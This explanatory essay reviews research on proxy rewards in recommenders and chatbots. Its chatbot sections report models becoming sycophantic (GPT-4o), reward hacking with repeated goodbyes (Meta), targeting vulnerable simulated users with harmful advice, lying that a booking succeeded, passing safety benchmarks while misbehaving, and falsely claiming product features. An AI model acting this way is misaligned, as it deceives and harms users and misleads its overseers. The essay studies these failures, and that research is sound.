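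These experiments are much stronger evidence than the predictions because Google assigned the rewards at random. The homepage result is the less surprising of the two, since quick return visits are an early form of frequent visiting and the system therefore increased roughly what it was rewarded for. Neither result shows that people were glad to visit more often.

YouTube has also deployed a system that converts short-term predictions into a ranking. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024) describe its objective as "long-term user satisfaction", which in this field often refers to users' behaviour rather than anything they have said.

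### Rewarding a lasting habit

At Spotify, Maystre and colleagues started from a hypothesis about why people stay. They propose that a recommendation helps in the long run mainly by starting a habit, such as listening to each new episode of a podcast. Their system ranks podcasts that a user has never tried by

score = P(listen) × (1 + D),

where P(listen) is the probability that the user tries the podcast if Spotify recommends it, and D is the number of days in the following two months on which they are likely to return to it. Suppose 10% of people would try a celebrity podcast and return on two days, while 6% would try a history podcast and return on nine. The scores are 0.10 × 3 = 0.3 and 0.06 × 10 = 0.6, so the history podcast ranks higher despite attracting fewer first listens.

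Spotify already had a model for the first factor. To estimate D, the researchers took people who had discovered each podcast at least 60 days earlier, counted the days they came back, and fitted a regression on their tastes. They included discoveries from anywhere in the app, which gave them far more data than recommendations alone. For podcasts with few listeners, they pulled the estimates towards a typical value.

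This pooling assumes that people who find a podcast through a recommendation return to it as often as similar people who find it by searching. The assumption is a form of full mediation, in which the recommendation can affect later listening only through the first listen. The researchers checked it directly in a live test, and the predicted number of return days closely matched the actual number.

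That test ran in 12 countries. Spotify gave each user a single recommendation and tracked its outcome for 60 days. The researchers analysed the 63% of users for whom the competing methods didn't all choose the same podcast. Ranking by the new score instead of P(listen) alone reduced first listens but raised time spent with the recommended podcast by 81%. The median listener's time rose by a similar proportion, so the gain did not come from a few extreme fans.

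The 81% doesn't show that people listened more overall, since the podcast could have replaced others. To check this, a second test changed a whole row of recommendations for nine weeks. In the eighth week, total podcast listening was 1.7% higher, and 5.4% more people had found a podcast they kept listening to. The effect took many weeks to develop, so a two-week test would have underestimated it.

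The theory behind the score assumes that people leave Spotify at a constant rate whatever it recommends, so the score can't account for recommendations that prevent or cause cancellations. The score also favours podcasts with frequent episodes. Someone who loves a six-part documentary and finishes it in a week may return on five days, while someone who half-listens to a daily news podcast could return on fifty.

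To value a recommendation for a podcast that a user already knows, Spotify would also have to subtract the listening that would happen without it. Raising the probability that a loyal listener plays today's episode from 94% to 95% changes almost nothing, while reminding someone who has drifted away may raise the probability from 5% to 20%. The researchers found this pattern in old data but had not tested such recommendations in a live experiment.

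### Learning the proxy from the outcome

Google and Spotify settled on a proxy before they trained a system to increase it. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DCEO*, learn the proxy itself from the long-term outcome, in the search engine of the Chinese shopping sites Taobao and Tmall. Their outcome is how much each user spends over four days. The search engine already predicts many short-term responses to each product, such as a click or a purchase above a certain price. The method combines 17 of these predictions:

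1. For each search, a neural network called the *actor* sets 17 weights, based on the user and the query. The weighted sum of the predictions is the product's proxy score.
2. The average score of everything the user saw that day becomes the user's proxy value, P. An adjustment estimates what it would have been if the user had seen exactly 100 products, because a better ranking can change how much people browse.
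3. A second network, the *critic*, predicts the user's four-day spending from P and the user's characteristics.
4. The critic makes the prediction again with P raised by 5%. The actor then changes its weights to make the difference between the two predictions larger.

The last step distinguishes this from choosing the best predictor. Suppose one proxy predicts spending very well because it is high for people who have already decided to buy a fridge, but raising it by 5% would add only 1% to spending. Another predicts spending less well, but raising it by 5% would add 3%. A team that picks the better predictor would choose the first proxy, whereas the actor should learn the second.

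The weights also adapt to the target. When the target was spending, the actor put 40% of the weight on the prediction of a click and most of the rest on predictions of purchases at various prices. When the researchers changed the target to the number of clicks over four days, the actor put 99.9% on the prediction of a click. A team that fixes its proxy first would have to work out the weights again whenever its goal changed.

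In offline tests, an actor trained to maximise predicted spending produced a proxy for which a 5% rise was estimated to increase spending by 2.2%. Training it to maximise this estimated effect instead raised the figure to 3.1%, and adding a second training goal raised it to 5.3%. The second goal rewards the actor when users whose proxy values are unusually high compared with similar users also spend unusually more than those users. This goal alone achieved 4.8%. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from a correlation that adjusts for users' characteristics, and less from optimising the estimated effect directly.

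All these percentages come from critics trained on logs. If the data don't show that someone had already decided to buy a fridge, a critic will attribute part of the effect of that decision to the ranking. The actor searches for weights with a large estimated effect, so it may also favour weights for which the critic is wrong. Zhang, Dong and colleagues acknowledge the confounding and suggest randomly varying how strongly the proxy influences the ranking, to provide experimental data for training the critic.

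The live test is more convincing. For 41 days, the ranking formula used the new proxy for one group of users and the usual prediction of spending, with the same weight, for another. Only the proxy differed, so the test isolates its effect better than the Netflix test does. The first group spent 0.36% more and made 0.12% more purchases, so they spent about 0.24% more per purchase, though the paper gives no margins of error. They may have found better products or just more expensive ones, and the paper has no data on returned goods or customers' opinions to show which.

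### When only the proxy improves

Spotify has also described proxies that failed. In the company blog post *When Proxy Metrics Break* (updated May 2026), Spotify data scientist Schultzberg recalls experiments in which a team raised a proxy by 20% and the long-term metric barely moved. He uses liked songs to show how this can happen. People who like a song usually intend to hear it again, so likes predict retention. If a team makes the like button larger or adds an animation, people press it more often without enjoying the music more. They may even return to a library cluttered with songs they don't love.

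Forecasts of a customer's lifetime value can hide the problem. Suppose likes account for 40% of such a forecast. A larger button that raises likes by 20% then raises the forecast by 8%, even if nothing else in users' behaviour has changed. Schultzberg recommends showing teams each component of the forecast, because a rise in only one is suspicious. He also recommends using several different proxies and keeping a holdout. Spotify often gives a new version to 90% of users and keeps the other 10% on the old one long enough to compare retention after six weeks.

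His main advice is to build features that help users, then use the proxy to check whether they worked. This isn't possible for a recommender trained on a proxy, because it is trained to raise that proxy. Its designers have to choose a proxy that is hard to raise without benefiting users, and check the result against something other than the proxy.

This may explain why the proxy in Spotify's podcast system succeeded where the others failed. A bigger button is enough to get more likes, but getting someone to return to a podcast on many days over two months is much harder. The researchers also checked that total podcast listening rose. Schultzberg doesn't say how many of Spotify's proxies failed in this way, so his account shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

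### Comparing the live results

| | Netflix | Google | Spotify | Taobao and Tmall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Scores for viewing, ratings and abandonment | Existing reward, multiplied for variety or quick return visits | Expected days of listening to a new podcast | Learned mixture of 17 predictions |
| Basis for choosing it | Past data and A/B tests | Prediction of visits five months later | Hypothesis about habits | Estimated effect on four-day spending |
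| Main live result | Engagement +0.24% | More frequent visits | Podcast listening +1.7% in week 8 | Spending +0.36% over 41 days |

*Live results from Wang, Pan and colleagues, Wang, Sharma and colleagues, Maystre and colleagues, and Zhang, Dong and colleagues.*

The four companies found their proxies by different methods, and each trained a large system on its proxy and improved a measure it cares about. The gains are small in percentage terms, but Netflix says that 0.24% is among its largest in years, which suggests that most changes to a mature recommender achieve less. Since companies mostly publish their successes, outsiders can't tell how many proxy rewards failed in live tests.

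These tests may be too short even to measure continued use. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, points out that a new algorithm gradually changes who is on the platform. Suppose 1,000 keen and 1,000 casual users join an app each month. Keen users watch for 60 minutes a day and 5% of them leave each month, while casual users watch for 10 minutes and 20% leave. The app settles at 20,000 keen users and 5,000 casual ones. A new ranking then halves the rate at which casual users leave. Their number eventually doubles and total viewing rises by 4%, but after one month it is up by only 0.4%. Average viewing per user starts to fall, from 50 minutes towards 43, because more of the users are casual. A team that judged the ranking by this average would reject it, even though it keeps more users. Ma doubts that even 150 days is always long enough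 for such changes to settle.

The main results all measure use or spending. Christakopoulou and colleagues and Bakhshi and colleagues at least train their rewards on users' survey answers, though these are only about single items. A company running a live test of a behavioural reward could also survey both groups, but it would need many answers. If 70% of users are satisfied, a relative gain of 0.3%, similar to those in the table, is about 0.2 percentage points. A margin of error that small would take about 400,000 answers from each group.

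## Chatbots trained on short-term signals from users

Unlike a recommender system, which selects from existing videos or products, a chatbot writes its own answers. Training it on users' reactions can therefore change what it tells people, including how much it flatters them. More activity can be a bad sign, as in the Bing experiment, because a long conversation may mean the user has to keep rephrasing the question.

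Suppose the video app adds a chatbot that gives advice on home repairs. A user asks about a dripping tap, reads that a new washer will fix it, and presses thumbs-up. The user learns whether the advice was right only after fitting the washer at the weekend, and the app never receives that information.

### A surrogate index for a chatbot at Amazon

Users rarely give even immediate ratings. *From Metrics to Meaning* (Zhao, Patterson and colleagues) describes an Amazon chatbot that looks up source articles before it answers. In one month, users asked it 1,413 questions and rated 58 of the answers. The next month, they asked 6,616 and rated 212. About 85% of the ratings were negative, perhaps because people mostly rate answers when something has gone wrong.

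The team had updated the chatbot between the two months and wanted to know whether users were more satisfied. They used a surrogate index, with automatic quality scores as the surrogates. Software based on a language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 on six measures, such as whether the sources support it and whether it covers every part of the question. The team fitted the index to the answers people had rated, then applied it to a much larger set of mostly unrated answers.

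| | Ratings alone | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on a topic with new source articles | −0.362 (200 answers) | −0.029 (1,264 answers) |
| Sample of all questions | +0.164 (134 answers) | −0.059 (3,302 answers) |

*Estimated effect of the update on users' ratings, from Zhao and colleagues. All four estimates are statistically significant.*

Both methods indicate that the update made answers on the first topic worse, but they give different results for the chatbot as a whole. The researchers trust the index more, because so few people leave ratings and those who do may have unusually strong opinions. But the index's weights come from those same people's ratings. If mostly annoyed users rate answers, the index predicts what annoyed users would think of the unrated ones. Its smaller estimates don't prove that it has removed a bias, because noise in the six scores would also pull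 the estimates towards zero.

The comparison also isn't randomised. The number of questions grew almost fivefold between the two months, so the users and their topics may have changed too. Full mediation requires the update to affect ratings only through the six scores, but none of them measures tone, so the index could miss a change that made the chatbot more flattering.

The team also used the index to test a further revision before launch. They took questions people had already asked, generated new answers with the revised version, and scored both the old and new answers. Because the questions were identical, a change in who was asking couldn't distort the result. The index predicted a small gain in ratings of 0.029 (95% interval 0.003 to 0.054). This is an easy way to reject a bad revision, but the index still predicts ratings that people give right after reading an answer.

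### What went wrong with GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The update made the model much more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users by flattering or agreeing with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

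OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, such as rewards for answers that are correct, safe or liked by users. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Invented numbers show how easily the balance can tip. Suppose the total reward for an answer is

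quality + w · p(thumbs-up),

where w is the weight on ratings. A frank answer has a quality of 0.8 and a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering one has a quality of 0.6 and an 80% chance. With w = 0.6, the frank answer wins by 1.10 to 1.08. With w = 0.7, the flattering answer wins by 1.16 to 1.15, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

OpenAI's checks before the launch didn't catch the problem. The offline tests looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. But the A/B test relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it partly measured what the new reward had trained the model to increase. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

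In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to test models for sycophancy before launch and to block launches over behavioural problems even when the A/B results look good. Because the update combined several changes, OpenAI's account can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

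### Meta's reward for hearts

An experiment at Meta better isolates the effect of such a reward, because the versions it compared differed only in the reward's weight. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to write messages that attract heart reactions, which they chose partly because hearts predict retention. When the share of hearts in a new user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, after adjusting for first-day usage. For thumbs-up ratings, the figure was 5%.

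This is only a correlation, and cheerful people may be more likely both to leave hearts and to come back. The link is also too weak to matter much here. Users leave hearts on about 0.1% of messages, so even the largest gain in the study, 28%, adds only 0.028 percentage points. If hearts really caused retention, and the same relationship held for such small changes, the odds of staying would be multiplied by

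1.08^(0.028/10) ≈ 1.0002,

a rise of about 0.02%.

The team trained a reward model on a million messages to predict whether a message would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests, but Meta had not trained any of those versions to attract hearts. The researchers then trained versions that were, combining the new reward with existing ones for helpfulness and safety, and tested each version on at least a million messages from users.

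| Weight on hearts | Hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

*Results from Han and colleagues. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 throughout. The helpfulness scores come from an offline test.*

The chatbot said goodbye more often because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. Adding farewells doesn't make the conversation more pleasant. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users whose messages made no sense. Engineers call this *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward in a way its designers didn't intend.

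Most of the gain probably came from a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where warmth may be part of what people want. But the reward model was poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones, and it sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, so that the chatbot could still say goodbye at the end of a conversation but would gain nothing by ending it early. Their live test measured hearts, so it doesn't show whether more people stayed.

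### Learning whom to manipulate

A chatbot can also adapt its answers to each user, including users who reward bad advice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small language model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to the users, and the researchers then trained it to make answers like those in the highest-rated conversations more likely and answers like those in the lowest-rated ones less likely.

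In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Most gave good ratings for sound advice. A few, whose background descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, gave good ratings for encouragement to give in. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

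The incentive is easy to see if each user gives 1 for the answer they prefer and 0 for the other:

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.02 |
| Sound advice for everyone | 0.98 |
| Encouragement for the vulnerable 2%, sound advice for the rest | 1.00 |

Only the last policy earns a perfect score. In an A/B test against a policy that gives everyone sound advice, it would appear to improve satisfaction by two points.

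In another setting, users asked for help booking a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of their trips, for example by mentioning bad weather.

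Adding standard safety data to training did little to stop the harmful advice in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model appeared safer than it was. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same on those tests as the original, presumably because nothing in the test questions suggested that the user was vulnerable.

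The experiment used simulated users designed to be exploitable, so it shows that training can find such people but not how many there are. Real users may also differ from each other in less obvious ways. But a company can't rule out the problem by checking average ratings, because targeting exploitable users raises the average.

### First impressions and four weeks of use

Researchers have to follow real people to find out how well early ratings predict later outcomes. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to versions that differed in how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship, for instance by joking, claiming to have feelings or taking a personal interest in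 the user. They controlled this with a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern that they added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity in measured doses.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot is, first session | +11 points |
| How engaging the chatbot is, 20th session | +4 points |
| How helpful it is | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 points |
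| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

*Relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones, from Kirk and colleagues. Points are on scales from 0 to 100.*

A company that tested these versions in a single session would overestimate their lasting appeal almost threefold. Measuring retention might not reveal the mistake, because people who feel sad when a conversation ends and want more AI companionship will probably come back. Yet their health scores were no better. The 95% interval for emotional health was −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so the experiment rules out all but a very small average benefit or harm.

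After four weeks, people still found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging, as the early ratings had suggested, but by a smaller margin. Over the month, about 23% of participants came to like their chatbot less while feeling sadder when conversations ended. The researchers estimate that the relationship-seeking versions produced one extra such case for every 23 people who used them.

Chatbots were most appealing when they were moderately relationship-seeking, at about half of the maximum. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was at just under a third of the maximum, and models had grown more relationship-seeking since 2023. Training on ratings from single conversations could explain this trend, but the experiment didn't test the cause.

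OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a similar experiment with ChatGPT, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

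Participants who spent longer with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it at the end of the month, even after adjusting for their starting levels on these measures. But they chose how long to talk, so this is a correlation. Someone who became lonelier during the month for other reasons may have talked to the chatbot more.

The voice versions also seemed to leave people less lonely than text did, but that estimate compares people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time. The expressive voice led people to use the chatbot for longer, an average of 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. If loneliness also makes people use it for longer, time spent is a collider, and comparing people with equal times could create a false difference between voice and text or hide a real one. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one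 is better than not using one.

### Companion chatbots and loneliness

Studies that measure loneliness right after a conversation tend to find a benefit. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports that people who talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week felt less lonely after each session. On most days they were also less lonely than a control group, although loneliness fell in that group too.

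Over longer periods, the evidence is less favourable but also weaker. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Loneliness seemed to lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, which may in turn have made them lonelier. The two sets of results are compatible, since a chatbot could provide relief for an evening and still leave someone with less human company over a year.

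The relationship between use and wellbeing also varies among users. In August 2026, *Nature Human Behaviour* published a Stanford study of 1,131 users of Character.AI, where people design chatbot characters and talk to them. Overall, heavier use was associated with higher wellbeing, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). But among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, heavier use was associated with lower wellbeing, especially if they used the service mainly for companionship.

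Because this was a survey, it can't show whether the chatbots made those people feel worse or people who already felt worse used them more. But it does reveal a risk for product teams, similar to the one with loyal and wavering subscribers. A surrogate index based on the overall pattern would count heavier use as a benefit even for isolated users, and the logs don't record how many close friends each user has.

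Asking people why they use a chatbot may not identify those who use it for companionship. Just under 12% of participants gave companionship as their main reason, but about half described their chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner. More than 80% of the conversations that 244 users shared with the researchers centred on emotional and social support.

### When users approve of worrying conversations

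Anthropic has compared worrying conversations with the ratings users gave them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to examine 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a serious risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

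In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. This held for all three types of risk. Training a chatbot on these ratings might therefore make such conversations more common. The researchers also tested a reward model that favours helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes preferred the riskier answer too.

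The ratings are observational, so users may have liked something else about those conversations. Some people may want to hand over a decision, and doing so isn't always harmful. The tools mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what someone did next.

In a few conversations, though, users reported back. In about 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, often to a partner or relative, and many immediately regretted it. One wrote that "it wasn't me". In about 50 others, people had come to believe conspiracy theories or other falsehoods that Claude had endorsed, and many acted on them, for example by ending relationships. Most still believed what Claude had told them. Asking users for a second rating later might correct the original rating in the first kind of case, but probably not in the second.

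### Rating an answer after its consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose collecting feedback only after people have seen what an answer leads to. When users rate advice immediately, they have to guess how it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess:

- immediate rating = the benefit that the user expects after the conversation
- hindsight rating = the benefit once the outcome is known.

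A chatbot can get better short-term feedback by making users too optimistic about a product. This doesn't improve their long-term satisfaction, because it doesn't change how well the product works.

Waiting for real outcomes is slow and can expose people to harm, so the researchers simulate them. Their main example is a shopping assistant:

1. A simulated customer needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks the chatbot about three products.
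2. The customer buys one of them or none.
3. A language model simulates the outcome, for instance that the television turns out not to have 8K.
4. The simulated customer compares two such experiences, and training favours the chatbot's behaviour in the better one.

The researchers score each outcome by its *utility*. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $500 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one costs $400 scores 0.8.

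Training the chatbot on immediate ratings raised its ratings but pushed utility below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training on hindsight ratings raised both ratings and utility. The researchers then tested the two chatbots on 200 real people, who rated the assistant after deciding what to buy and again after those who bought a product had learned whether it met their needs.

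| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

*Results from Liang and colleagues. Regret means choosing to return the product.*

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were indistinguishable, although one misled people so often that they would have been better off buying nothing. This is strong evidence that the timing of a rating matters, because the researchers assigned people to the chatbots at random and knew the right answer in each case. The conditions also favoured hindsight ratings, because the outcome was a simple fact that participants learned within minutes.

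People who didn't buy anything learned nothing further, so a chatbot that talked someone out of a good purchase would not have received a worse rating afterwards. The booking chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment could avoid negative feedback in the same way, by persuading people not to travel. A simulation can show what the customer missed, but a company that follows up with real users usually can't find this out.

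Simulated outcomes also have to be realistic. Liang and colleagues point out that errors in the simulator don't reward deception as long as the simulator ignores what the chatbot said. But a chatbot trained on wrong outcomes can still learn to give bad advice. A language model can easily predict that a television without 8K will disappoint someone who needs it. Simulating how a month of conversations affects someone's loneliness would be much harder, because researchers don't yet know what the effect is.

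The repair chatbot is somewhere in between. The team could ask a random sample of users a week later whether the tap still drips, then train a reward model on the answers to predict the missing ones, as platforms do with satisfaction surveys. For loneliness, one question after a week wouldn't be enough. The team would have to randomly assign people to different versions and measure their wellbeing before and after, as Kirk and colleagues did, and include a group that doesn't use the chatbot.
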